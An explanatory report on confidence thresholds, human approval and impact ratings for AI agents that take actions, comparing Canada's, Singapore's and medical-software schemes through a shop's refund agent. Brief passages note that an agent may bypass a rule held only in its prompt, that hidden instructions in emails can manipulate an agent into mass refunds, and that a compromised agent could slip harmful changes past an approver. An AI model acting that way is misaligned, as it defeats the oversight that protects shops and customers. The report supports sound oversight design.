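# Confidence thresholds and human review for AI agents that take actions

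## What changes when an AI system acts instead of suggesting?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over several steps by calling software tools. Some tools only fetch information, such as the status of an order. Others make a change to an outside system, called a write-back, such as editing a record, sending a message or making a payment. When an AI system only suggests a write-back, a person has to carry it out and can prevent a bad one by doing nothing. If the system acts on its own, a mistake goes through unless a control already in place stops it.

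A customer-service agent for an online shop might read orders, draft refunds and issue them. The same model, with the same knowledge of the returns policy, could do all three, but the software around it would differ.

### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. *How tool use works*, part of the AI company Anthropic's developer documentation, describes tool use as a contract in which the developer specifies which operations exist and what inputs they take, and the model chooses when to call them. For the refund agent, one pass runs as follows.

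1. The shop's software sends the model the customer's message and a list of available tools.
2. The model replies with a structured request: the name of the refund tool, an order number, an amount.
3. The shop's software reads that request and runs it against the payment system.
4. The software returns the result to the model, which either makes another request or writes its final answer.

OpenAI documents the same sequence for its own models, and there too the application's code executes the call.

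The natural place for a check is between steps 2 and 3, when the refund is a few lines of data and no money has moved. The software can run the request, refuse it, or hold it until a person answers. Developers don't have to add a check, though. Anthropic's *Tool runner (SDK)* documents ready-made code that runs tools whenever the model calls them, and directs developers who want human approval to write their own loop. For some tools, developers don't control this step. Anthropic runs web search and code execution on its own servers, and the operation has usually finished by the time the developer sees it. The specification of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, but lets application developers decide how that works.

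A developer could also write "ask before refunding" into the model's instructions, but this is weaker than a check in the shop's own code, which applies regardless of what the model writes. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends enforcing approval in the surrounding system where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule that exists only in its prompt.

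Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, call the code around the model the harness. In their account, the model proposes actions, the harness mediates them, and the environment changes. It makes little sense to assess the model's safety without considering the other two, since a weak model can hold broad credentials and a very capable one may have no authority to act.

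### Reach and autonomy

People often confuse two properties of an agent, which IMDA calls action-space and autonomy. Action-space is what the agent can reach and change. Its tools, and its permissions on those tools, determine this. Autonomy is how much the agent decides alone, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved.

An agent's reach depends mainly on whether it can only read data or also write it. An agent with read access to the order database can retrieve an order but cannot alter it. IMDA also distinguishes between sandboxes (environments that cannot affect any other system), an organisation's internal systems, and external systems. The refund agent reads from an internal database and, if it issues refunds, writes to an external payment service. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, also distinguishes tools for a narrow environment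 from tools for a general one. A refund function is narrow, while a tool that operates a web browser is general, and it is nearly impossible to list in advance everything an agent could do with a browser.

Software can use the read/write distinction directly. The Model Context Protocol blog (2026) describes labels that mark a tool as read-only or destructive. In its example, an application might automatically approve a read-only tool from a trusted server but ask for confirmation before running a destructive one. The server must be trusted because a destructive tool mislabelled as read-only would run without confirmation.

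An agent's autonomy can vary while its reach stays fixed. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, gives the example of an agent that can call only a calculator but runs all day in the background with nobody watching. It has high autonomy and almost no reach. Another agent might have dozens of tools but ask its user before using them.

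Huang (2025), in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, criticizes a scheme from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, for not separating an agent's access from its independence. AWS had sorted agents into four scopes along a single line, from read-only systems that people start by hand to fully autonomous ones that start themselves. Huang points out that this line poorly fits a fraud monitor that examines millions of transactions a day on its own but cannot block any of them. Huang considers the monitor less risky than an agent that can write but needs approval each time, because a compromised write-capable agent could get a harmful change past its approver. Yet Huang's own scoring formula, which multiplies a number for read or write access by a number for independence, gives the monitor 3 and the other agent 2, so apparently even this one scheme does not settle how the two properties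 trade off. Read-only access also carries risk, since Huang sees a large-scale leak of customer data as the monitor's main danger.

### One refund, three designs

The shop can deploy its agent in three versions.

| | Drafts the refund | Issues it after approval | Issues it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last check before money moves | The employee who enters the refund | The employee who clicks "approve" | Any limits in the software |
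| Pace at which errors spread | As fast as staff enter refunds | As fast as staff approve them | As fast as customers ask |
| Undoing a mistake | Discard the draft | Reject the request; after approval, recover the money | Recover the money, perhaps from many customers |

Suppose the agent handles 1,000 refunds a day and gets 2% of them wrong. If it only drafts refunds, 20 bad drafts a day reach an employee, who has to open the payment screen and enter each amount. This is slow, but the employee sees the order. Approving a refund that the agent has prepared takes only one click, but at thirty seconds per case, a thousand approvals still take more than eight hours, so the shop has a reason to speed them up or require fewer of them. When the agent issues refunds alone, all 20 wrong payments go out every day until somebody notices. If the agent has misread a rule in the returns policy, it repeats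 the mistake in every case the rule covers.

IMDA warns that agents can act too quickly for oversight to detect and stop an unauthorised action before it does harm. It also warns that an error at one step can grow at later ones. A misread order could lead to a wrong refund, then a confirmation email, then a false entry in the stock records, and reversing the payment would correct only the refund. IMDA lists payments, sent communications and permanent data deletion among irreversible actions. "Irreversible" is a little strong for refunds, since a shop can ask for its money back, although the customer may not return it.

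Most shops would not pick one version for everything. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* advises developers to have agents hand high-risk decisions, such as large refunds, to a person, according to BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows*. Dayos, an automation company whose case IMDA describes, divided its internal IT requests this way. Its agent resolves about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, with only the requesting user confirming the outcome. For another 30%, it diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes. One agent can therefore have several levels of autonomy, depending on the type of action.

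### Scales of autonomy

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed ten levels of automation, from a person who does everything to a computer that acts and ignores the person. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens applied such levels separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* grades agents by the role left to the user, and treats the level as a design decision that developers can make independently of the model's capability. IMDA adapts the paper's five roles into four degrees of human involvement.

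| User's role in the Knight Institute essay | What the refund agent would do | Nearest degree in IMDA's version |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Look up an order or word a reply when the employee asks | Agent proposes, human operates |
| Collaborator | Share the case with the employee, who can edit its plan or take over | Agent and human collaborate |
| Consultant | Run the case and ask the employee for guidance, for instance on a borderline claim | No separate degree |
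| Approver | Run the case and stop only when stuck or when a consequential step needs sign-off | Agent operates, human approves |
| Observer | Run the case and pay; the employee can read the log and switch the agent off | Agent operates, human observes |

The match is loose because the essay's operator does the planning and calls on the agent for help, whereas in IMDA's lowest degree the agent proposes and a person approves every action. The word "approves" is more likely to mislead. Under "agent operates, human approves", IMDA requires approval only at critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a preset amount. Approval before any payment belongs to "agent and human collaborate". A shop where an employee approves each refund is therefore at the "agent and human collaborate" degree, while a shop at the "agent operates, human approves" degree may send every small refund without anyone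 checking it. These categories may also change, as CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) reports that the government is reviewing its frameworks to account for more autonomous agents.

### When a suggestion works as an action

All of these scales assume that the person involved exercises real judgment. If an employee accepts every draft, the drafting agent is in effect issuing the refunds, and the review adds only a short delay and a human name on the record. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* compares an agent that can earn revenue alone with one that needs a user's approval to do it, and argues that the risks are similar if a simple approval is the only safeguard.

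The quantity that matters is the catch rate, the share of wrong or dangerous actions that a reviewer, human or machine, stops. If an agent proposes *N* refunds, a share *e* of them is wrong, and the reviewer's catch rate is *c*, then the number of wrong refunds that go out is

*N* × *e* × (1 − *c*).

If 2% of 1,000 refunds are wrong, 20 wrong refunds go out when nobody reviews them. A reviewer who catches 90% of the errors reduces that to 2. One who catches 10% reduces it to 18, which is hardly better than no review, even though the organisation chart shows a reviewer in both cases.

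Automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without enough checking, lowers *c*. IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or modify an agent's actions, since a low rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping, though it may also mean that the agent is usually right. A careful reviewer of the refund agent would reject about 2% of its proposals, and a careless one might reject 1%. Telling them apart requires some independent knowledge of which proposals were wrong.

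An agent can also be designed to ask for approval less often after the first time. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, another of IMDA's cases, asks before it runs a shell command (a direct instruction to the computer), but the permission then lasts for that project or command. Later runs can proceed without new approval unless a monitor flags them as suspicious. Zhu and Cai similarly warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

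An action that people can cancel before it takes effect is close to a suggestion. For example, a shop might hold every refund an agent issues for a day before releasing the money, so that an employee can cancel it. The delay only helps if an employee checks the refunds during that day.

### The controls and their place in the loop

Some controls are in place before the agent receives its first message. The organisation or a government may give the system an impact rating, which grades how much harm it could do and determines its safeguards. Greater autonomy is one reason for a higher rating. The organisation also sets the autonomy level, which is how much the agent may decide and do before a person has to agree. Bounded permissions are technical limits on what the agent can access or change, whatever it decides. For example, a refund tool might reject any amount above the price of the order.

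Other controls apply after the model requests an action and before the system executes it. One is a confidence threshold, the minimum estimated probability of being right that the agent needs to act without asking. If the shop sets the threshold at 95% and the agent estimates a 90% chance that it is right, the case goes to an employee. Handing a decision to a person in this way is called escalation. How well the threshold works depends on the agent's calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy. If the agent is well calibrated, nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be right.

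Human approval, which is what people usually mean by "human in the loop", means that a person approves or rejects a particular action before it runs. Review of all outputs goes further and requires a person to check every result before it takes effect. For the refund agent, that would include replies to customers as well as payments. An automated approver is a separate model or classifier that allows or blocks the agent's actions in place of a person.

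An audit trail is a record, kept outside the agent, of what the agent did, under what authority, and who approved it. It does not prevent a wrong refund, but it lets the shop find the other customers who received one.

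## How does autonomy raise an impact rating?

A shop that lets its refund agent pay customers would expect the agent's impact rating to rise, but how much depends on the scheme. In the Canadian federal government's scheme, one of the 65 questions is about autonomy, and it is apparently worth a few points out of 169. Singapore's framework for AI agents lists autonomy as a factor that makes harm more likely, and the power to change records as one that makes harm more severe. An international scheme for medical software, which has four categories, places a product up to two categories higher if doctors act on its output immediately than if they use it as background information.

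### How Canada scores a project

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment when they fully or partly automate an administrative decision. An administrative decision is one that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether to grant a permit or benefit. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated in May 2026, describes the scoring.

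1. The department answers 65 risk questions. The points for its answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169. Questions about data can contribute 55 points and questions about the effects of the decision 52. The rest concern the project (22), the system (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8).
2. The department answers 41 questions about mitigation, such as whom it consulted and whether the system keeps an audit trail. These carry up to 77 points.
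3. If the mitigation score reaches 80% of its maximum, which takes 62 points, the raw score falls by 15%. Below 62 points it does not change.
4. The final score, as a percentage of 169, gives the impact level.

| Level | Impact | Percentage of maximum | Points (rounding to the nearest percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little to none | 0–25% | 0–43 |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% | 44–85 |
| III | High | 51–75% | 86–127 |
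| IV | Very high | 76–100% | 128–169 |

A project with 90 risk points has 53% of the maximum, which puts it at Level III. If the department also has 62 mitigation points, it deducts 13.5 points from the risk score. That leaves 76.5 points, or 45% of the maximum, and lowers the project to Level II. The level determines the safeguards, including how closely people must be involved in each decision.

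The same deduction would bring any project with a raw score between 86 and 100 down from Level III to Level II. It is all or nothing, so a department with 61 mitigation points gets no deduction. Two published assessments, both made with an older version of the questionnaire, fall on either side of the cut-off. PSPC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)*, from Public Services and Procurement Canada, covers a prototype assistant for staff who resolve pay problems. The project had 37 mitigation points, which lowered its raw score from 54 to 46. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), from the immigration department, covers a tool that sorts work permit applications. That project had 35 mitigation points and kept its full score of 52. Both projects were at Level II with or without the deduction.

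### How many points autonomy carries

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives departments two possible answers to the question on autonomy: full automation, in which the system makes an administrative decision, and partial automation, in which it supports an officer with "assessments, recommendations, intermediate decisions, or other outputs".

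The pay assistant and the work permit tool both count as partial automation, for 2 points. So does a machine-learning model that sorts a backlog of employment insurance claims awaiting recalculation, described in Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*. The three systems have very different amounts of authority.

| Assessment | What the system does | Points for automation | Final score | Level |
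|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPC | Gives pay staff information and recommendations, and never acts itself | 2 | 46 | II |
| IRCC | Finds routine applicants eligible and records this in the case system; an officer makes the final decision | 2 | 52 | II |
| Employment and Social Development Canada | Predicts which recalculations would change nothing, so that the department can close them | 2 | 30 | I |

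Only the work permit tool writes back in the strict sense, because it sends its approvals directly to the department's case management system. It uses fixed rules written by staff, not machine learning, but the questionnaire covers both. The insurance model has the lowest score of the three, although it arguably has the most autonomy. Once it predicts "no change", an officer looks at the claim only in a random spot check or if the claimant asks. The department reports that the model identifies such claims correctly 90% of the time, and describes the worst case as a claimant who is owed more money and does not get it.

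All three departments chose "partial", so none of the three assessments shows the points for full automation. The Treasury Board Secretariat's description doesn't show them either, because it gives maximum scores only for whole areas. No single answer in the assessments earned more than 4 points, so full automation is probably worth no more than that. If it is worth 4, moving from partial to full automation adds 2 points, or 1.2% of the current maximum.

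An increase of 2 points is enough to move a project up a level only if its score is already just below the next level. The line between Levels II and III is at about 85 points, so a project would need at least 84 to cross it. Even if the increase were 4 points, the project would need at least 82. By comparison, the deduction for mitigation takes 13.5 points off a score of 90. A department could therefore give a system full authority, improve its paperwork enough to qualify for the deduction, and end with a lower rating than before.

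The point values may have changed since these assessments. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 51 risk questions and a maximum of 126 points. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* includes what appears to be an earlier assessment of the insurance project, with 27 points and a Level II rating. The later assessment has 30 points but is rated Level I. Scores from different versions are therefore hard to compare, so the estimate of 2 extra points is rough.

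### What the Canadian score responds to instead

Several other answers in the published assessments add more points than partial automation does. The work permit tool received 4 points because it connects to other IT systems, 4 because it draws on several sources of data, and 4 because one part of the department built it and another uses it.

Suppose a federal department used the refund agent to return permit fees. The versions that draft refunds and that pay after approval would probably both count as partial automation, because an employee makes the decision in each. Only the version that pays without approval would count as full automation. All three would get the same points for using personal information and for connecting to other systems, since reading the payment database is already a connection. The risk questions in the 2025 wording cover write access to connected systems only indirectly,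 for example when a department has to say how reversible the effects of a decision are. In the older assessments, "reversible" added 1 point and "likely reversible" added 2.

Moving to full automation could also change other answers. The department might have to report major effects on its staff, or a task that no employee performs today. These answers could add more points than the question on autonomy, although they depend on how the department describes its project.

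Departments sometimes describe similar things differently. PSPC classed the people its pay assistant affects, public servants with pay problems, as particularly vulnerable, which added 3 points to its score. Employment and Social Development Canada answered "no" to the same question about people who claim employment insurance. It also said that its model exercises no judgement, which kept its score 4 points lower. Each answer is defensible, but each changes the score by more than the choice between partial and full automation probably would.

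The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also tells departments to select the option with the fewest points when they do not know the answer to a question. A department that has not yet worked out how its agent could fail may therefore get a lower rating than one that has.

Officials set the points for each question by judging its importance relative to the others, according to Kaye's *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, an August 2024 article for the World Privacy Forum. The 2 points for partial automation therefore reflect officials' judgement and do not measure how much harm automation causes. Kaye warns that people can misread scores from self-assessments of this sort, particularly where guidance is thin. Benoit Deshaies, one of the officials in charge, told Kaye that the quality of assessments had improved over five years but still varied. Departments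 do not have to work with the Treasury Board team on their assessments.

### How Singapore separates impact from likelihood

IMDA's framework defines risk as a function of impact (how severe the harm would be) and likelihood (how probable it is). It lists the factors that affect each, but has no points or levels.

| Factors that affect impact | Factors that affect likelihood |
|---|---|
| How much error the field tolerates | The agent's level of autonomy |
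| Access to sensitive data | Complexity of the task |
| Access to external systems | Exposure to external systems |
| Whether the agent can write as well as read, and how many actions it can take | Whether an outside company provides or runs the agent |
| Whether its actions are easy to reverse | Complexity of the whole system, for example several agents working together |

Version 1.5 of the framework, from May 2026, added system complexity and the use of third-party products to the risk factors. Its summary of changes lists no change to how the framework treats autonomy, which is still a factor in likelihood.

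External systems appear in both columns because they can increase both the impact and the likelihood of a failure. An agent connected to a payment service can do damage there. An agent that reads customers' emails may come across text written to manipulate it, such as a hidden instruction to refund every order.

IMDA's framework explains the effect of write access on the refund agent more clearly than the Canadian questionnaire does. The agent's potential impact rises once it can issue payments, even if an employee approves every one. How much it rises depends partly on how reversible the agent's actions are. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which it can reschedule, with one that sends emails to outsiders.

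The table rates autonomy only by whether an agent plans its own workflow or follows a fixed procedure, on the reasoning that an agent with more freedom is less predictable and so makes more errors. It has no separate factor for whether a person approves the agent's actions, although the framework elsewhere includes human involvement in its definition of autonomy. A refund agent that follows a strict ten-step procedure and pays without approval would therefore score well on this factor, because it may make few errors, even though nobody is there to stop the ones it makes.

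Dayos, the automation company whose three tiers for IT requests IMDA describes, avoided this problem by leaving autonomy out of its rating. It scored each type of request on three questions: how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores then determined how much autonomy the agent got. This order makes sense for a new system because the organisation still has to decide how much autonomy to allow. An organisation that sets the level of autonomy first and includes it in the rating may have to rate the system again if the rating leads it to add an approval step.

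### How medical software is graded

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published risk categories for medical software in 2014. The category depends on how serious the patient's condition is and how directly the software's output leads to action.

| Patient's condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives clinical management | Output informs clinical management |
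|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

Category IV is the highest. Software "treats or diagnoses" if someone will use its output to take immediate or near-term action. It "drives" management if it guides the next test or treatment, or helps sort patients by urgency. It "informs" management if its output adds to what the doctor knows but does not lead to immediate or near-term action.

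Software that analyses brain scans from patients with a suspected stroke could fall into any of three categories depending on its role, even if the image analysis is much the same. Doctors must quickly tell a blocked vessel from a bleed because the treatment for one can be fatal in the other. If they choose the treatment based on the software's result, the software belongs in Category IV. If it only moves urgent scans to the front of the specialist's queue, it would be in Category III. If it only adds reference information on similar cases, it would be in Category II.

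In all of these versions, even Category IV, a doctor gives the patient the drug. The scheme therefore measures how much the next action depends on the output, whereas Singapore's measures write access. By this standard, a refund agent whose drafts go straight into the payment screen is close to "treats or diagnoses", even though an employee types in the amount.

The effect of moving across the table also depends on how serious the condition is. Software that goes from informing to diagnosing rises by two categories if the condition is critical or serious, but by only one if it is not serious. The Canadian questionnaire adds the points for automation to the rest of the score, so they are the same whether the decision is trivial or life-changing.

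### Does autonomy make harm worse, or only more likely?

For a single action, there is a strong case for counting autonomy toward likelihood rather than impact. A wrong refund of $50 costs the shop $50 whether an employee or the agent sends it. Review by an employee changes only the chance that the wrong refund goes out.

The argument weakens when the same agent handles thousands of cases. In the earlier example, the agent sent 20 wrong payments a day without review and 2 a day with a careful reviewer. Suppose each wrong payment costs $50 and the shop takes ten days to find the fault. The loss is $10,000 without review and $1,000 with it. If the shop counts the fault as one incident, autonomy makes that incident ten times as costly.

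Autonomy may also delay the discovery of errors. An employee who sees several odd drafts in one morning can report a problem, whereas an agent that makes payments without review may repeat the error until the accounts fail to balance. After thirty days the loss would be $30,000, and some customers would have spent the money. The shop may no longer be able to reverse errors that it could have reversed in the first week.

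Autonomy can reasonably count towards either impact or likelihood, depending on whether an organisation rates single actions or a system in use. The choice makes no difference if the organisation multiplies likelihood by impact, since doubling either one doubles the result, but it matters a great deal if the rules depend on impact alone. For example, a shop might require approval for any action with an impact of 4 or more out of 5. If the shop counts autonomy as likelihood, greater autonomy will never trigger that rule.

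Canada's total "impact score" doesn't settle whether autonomy raises impact or likelihood, because it includes answers that bear mainly on likelihood, such as whether the algorithm is hard to explain. The question doesn't arise in the medical categories, which leave out probability and grade how directly an output leads to action.

In a November 2025 consultation, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed another option, in which financial firms rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and the firm's reliance on it. Reliance includes how much autonomy the AI has and how far people are involved. Rating reliance separately lets a bank record that a system has a modest effect on each customer but runs with almost no human involvement. The bank still has to decide how to combine the three ratings.

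Of these approaches, the medical table best fits the arithmetic of the refund example. Review prevents more harm when each error is more serious, so removing it should raise the rating more for decisions where errors are serious than for those where they are minor. An additive score cannot do this if it adds the same number of points for autonomy to every decision, whatever that number is.

### Whose harm counts

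The work permit tool can find an applicant eligible but can never refuse anyone or recommend a refusal. IRCC therefore concluded that the tool itself has no negative impacts, and chose the lowest option for effects on rights, health and economic interests.

The refund agent could work under a similar limit. If it may approve refunds but must pass every doubtful claim to an employee, it can't cost customers money by wrongly refusing them. The shop pays for the agent's mistakes. On a scale that counts only harm to customers, such an agent could have a lot of autonomy and a low rating. The shop's owner would want a scale that also counts the shop's losses.

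Even for applicants, the reasoning is incomplete. People whom the tool does not sort as routine go to an officer for ordinary processing, and presumably wait longer than those it approves. If the rules send one group to officers more often than another, that group is worse off even though the tool has refused nobody. The 2025 wording of the questionnaire addresses this more directly by requiring departments to estimate the harm to people whom a system wrongly includes or overlooks, and to say whether being left out of its use could have a negative effect.

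### When staff always follow the advice

Under all the schemes that give credit for human involvement, an organisation can get a lower rating by describing its system as decision support, even if its staff accept nearly everything the system recommends.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions uses a tool that matches new claims for a sickness benefit to medical profiles, and an employee then reviews the case. According to an opinion piece in Computer Weekly, the department accepts in its risk assessment that the employee's decision could become less meaningful if they simply follow the tool's suggestion.

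Harm can also occur when a system makes no formal decisions. In the Netherlands, the tax authority used a risk-scoring system to select childcare benefit claims for officials to check. Thousands of families went into debt after the authority wrongly accused them of fraud or demanded repayment, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021. Very strict repayment rules contributed to the damage, so it can't be attributed to the scores alone. Still, the fact that an official makes the final decision is weak evidence that a system's impact is low.

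Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies to both full and partial automation, even when an officer makes the final decision. It covers systems that recommend approval or denial, score a client, or just summarise a file for the officer who will decide on eligibility.

Whether a system is covered depends on its influence on human judgement and has little to do with whether it changes records. A summary that changes no record is covered if an officer relies on it. Software that automatically emails an employee when it finds certain keywords is not covered, although it acts on its own, and a system that calculates a cost from published prices is not covered either. A refund agent that drafts recommendations on disputed fees would be covered, but one that only multiplies a published fee by the number of unused months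 probably would not be, even if it also sent the payment.

Under the scope rule, a department cannot avoid the assessment by keeping an officer in the process, which resolves half of the objection. But on the questionnaire, partial automation is still likely to earn fewer points than full automation, whether officers reject one recommendation in five or none. The question is about the system's formal role, and no risk question covers how often staff depart from its advice.

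IRCC trains officers not to let the tool's sorting influence them, and it monitors whether they reach the same positive eligibility findings as the tool. This comparison reveals little unless the officers judge the application without knowing the tool's result.

The rules cover changes in software better than changes in how staff use it. The Government of Canada requires a department to update the assessment when it changes what a system does in a way that could affect decisions, so the department would have to rescore an agent that went from drafting refunds to issuing them. But if employees gradually stop reading the drafts, nothing triggers a new assessment before the next scheduled review, because the software hasn't changed. Even at that review, the department would notice that the agent had become more autonomous only if it measured how staff use the drafts.

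## Which controls do rules and guidance require at each level?

Canada's scheme sets fixed controls for each impact level. Software may decide alone at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. Singapore's framework has no levels and lists kinds of action that should wait for approval. Privacy laws in the EU, the UK and California apply to decisions that seriously affect someone, and a company's duties depend on whether a person was really involved in the decision.

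If an employee clicks "approve" on every case without reading it, that would probably count as human review under some of these rules but clearly would not under others.

### Canada's four levels

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* binds federal departments. The Government of Canada amended the directive in June 2025, and its *Progress on AI in government* lists stronger accountability for senior officials among the improvements. The table follows the draft amendments in the government's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), so the adopted wording may differ.

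| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | The system may decide without direct human involvement; people check its quality and can override it | Same as Level I | A person reviews the system's output and makes the final decision | Same as Level III |
| Peer review before launch | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
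| Staff training | How to use the system and explain it in general terms | Same as Level I | Also covers how the system works technically; staff must repeat it | Same as Level III |
| Who approves the launch | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

An assistant deputy minister is a senior official in charge of a program, the deputy head is the department's top official, and the Treasury Board is a committee of cabinet ministers. The 2023 text of the directive divided human involvement and peer review between the levels in the same way, but it required less at the lower levels, with no training at Level I and no approval to launch at Level I or Level II.

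The main change in requirements comes between Levels II and III. If a department rates its permit-fee refund agent at Level II, the agent may decide claims and pay them. At Level III, an officer has to decide every claim. The 15% deduction for mitigation is therefore important, because it can move a project from Level III to Level II and remove the need for a human decision. Consultation and good records count as mitigation, but they do not ensure that a person reviews each claim.

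The directive's requirements apply to decisions and do not distinguish between drafting and write-back. At Level III, an agent may send the payment if an officer made the decision. A Level III agent that only recommends refusals still needs the same human review as one connected to the payment system.

Oddly, the assessments in the previous section placed the employment insurance model, arguably the most autonomous of the three, at Level I, which has the lightest controls. The work permit tool, at Level II, needs a peer review. The immigration department went further than the directive required by having an officer make the final decisions.

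Peer review could correct some of the inconsistent scoring. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), reviewers first compare the department's questionnaire answers with the evidence, and continue only once the department has dealt with any discrepancies. The guide suggests allowing one to three months and strongly recommends using several experts at every level that requires a review. But Level I projects don't require one, so a department that wrongly rates its system Level I can skip the review that might have caught the error.

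An employee who approves recommendations without reading them arguably complies with the 2023 text, which requires "specific human intervention points" and a final decision by a human, because a click satisfies both. The draft amendments are stricter. They require people to review the system's output for "accuracy and appropriateness", which nobody can do without opening the case. Departments must also document each override and use those records to find problems. If staff had accepted 10,000 recommendations without one override, the record would at least prompt someone to ask why. From Level II upward, a client whose claim the department denies must receive an explanation of how officers used the system's output, which would be hard to write if the officers had approved the denial without reading the case.

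### Actions that should wait for approval

IMDA's framework attaches approval to individual actions, which suits an agent that does some harmless things and some dangerous ones. It names four kinds:

- High-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, making final decisions in healthcare or law, or doing something that may create liability. The refund agent might be about to tell a customer in writing that a faulty heater caused a fire.
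- Irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments.
- Atypical behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's job or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. For the shop, this could be a refund far above the usual amount.
- Actions that the user has chosen to approve, such as purchases over a certain sum. A branch manager might ask to see every refund above $200.

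A shop can write rules for high-stakes and irreversible actions in advance. Detecting atypical behaviour is harder, because the shop needs a record of normal behaviour and a monitor that compares each action with it. A fraudster who asks for many ordinary-looking refunds would not trigger a rule about unusual amounts.

IMDA presents user-defined approvals as an addition to the organisation's own rules. In its Tencent case, users can also loosen the controls. CodeBuddy's users or their organisations set a default permission level for each project, and Tencent's examples include more permissive settings for routine edits to internal documentation. This reduces the number of requests people have to answer, but it also lets users who find approvals inconvenient switch some of them off.

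IMDA does not seem to intend that every refund wait for approval, although its entry for payments would require this if read literally. It offers the list as examples of what an organisation "can" include, and elsewhere it describes agents that need approval only for payments above a preset amount. One of its cases, the data privacy company Terminal 3, uses an agent to run a monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director authorises the employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and a ceiling for the total bank transfer. The software blocks anything outside these limits, so nobody has to approve each salary. A shop could do the same with a daily refund limit, although setting it too high would let more mistaken refunds through without review.

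IMDA also advises that the approval request be short, state the risk, perhaps include a confidence score, and leave out long logs. The reviewer can accept or reject a simple action, but for a complicated plan it may be better to let the reviewer edit it. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests requiring a written justification before the reviewer approves or rejects. The system should refuse by default if no approver is available or no approval policy covers the action.

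The framework is guidance, so an employee who clicks without reading breaks no rule, but IMDA expects the organisation to look for such people. Besides override rates, it recommends measuring how long reviewers take and identifying those whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. Measuring response time would catch an employee who approves each refund in two seconds, but comparing reviewers with each other would not if they were all that fast. Requiring a written justification stops helping once staff start pasting the same sentence.

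### How Dayos set its tiers

The Dayos scheme for IT requests shows how a company can turn scores for severity, reversibility and feasibility of review into specific controls.

| Tier | Typical requests | Severity and reversibility | What the agent may do | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (60% of tickets) | Password resets, access requests, status enquiries | Low, fully reversible | Propose a solution and carry it out, adjusting until the requester confirms | A reviewer audits a selection biweekly |
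| 2 (30%) | Changes to the chart of accounts, corrections to links between systems, failed connections | Moderate, partly reversible | Check logs, query systems and write up a proposed fix | A qualified engineer signs off before anything runs |
| 3 (10%) | Production deployments, security changes, changes to permissions | High, hard to reverse | Nothing | People do the work |

Dayos checked whether a person could review the agent's steps before relying on human review, which is unusual. A risk rating normally covers how bad an error would be and perhaps how likely it is, and companies then assume they can add a reviewer where the rating is high. If an error would be serious and nobody could realistically review the steps, approval is the wrong control and the company should keep the agent away from the task. If errors are mild and easy to undo, the company can let the agent act and audit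 a sample later.

For the refund agent, the shop might put a refund in Tier 1 if the warehouse has scanned the returned item and the amount is small. A disputed claim about a damaged item would go in Tier 2. A request to change the bank account for a customer's refunds would probably go in Tier 3, because such requests are a common way to steal money.

The scheme has two weak points. First, the tier depends on the type of ticket, but the agent itself reads the ticket and judges how urgent and complex it is. If it mistakes a permission change for a routine access request, the ticket gets Tier 1 treatment and no engineer sees it. The two categories are similar enough for this to happen. The case study describes no separate check on the sorting other than the audits.

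Second, correcting a "fully reversible" action does not always undo its consequences. Dayos says that errors in Tier 1 do no lasting damage because it can correct every action. But if the agent resets a password for an impostor, the impostor may have copied the employee's files by the next audit, and resetting the password again won't undo that. Asking the requester to confirm the action won't catch the error, because the impostor will confirm it. A customer who receives too large a refund also has a reason not to report it.

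Dayos reports that it replaced its old ticketing system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. The case study is good evidence that a company can run a tiered scheme, but it doesn't report how many tickets the agent got wrong in any tier, so it provides no evidence that Dayos assigned actions to the right tiers. Dayos treats the tier boundaries as provisional and plans to reconsider some Tier 3 actions once better safeguards have been shown to work.

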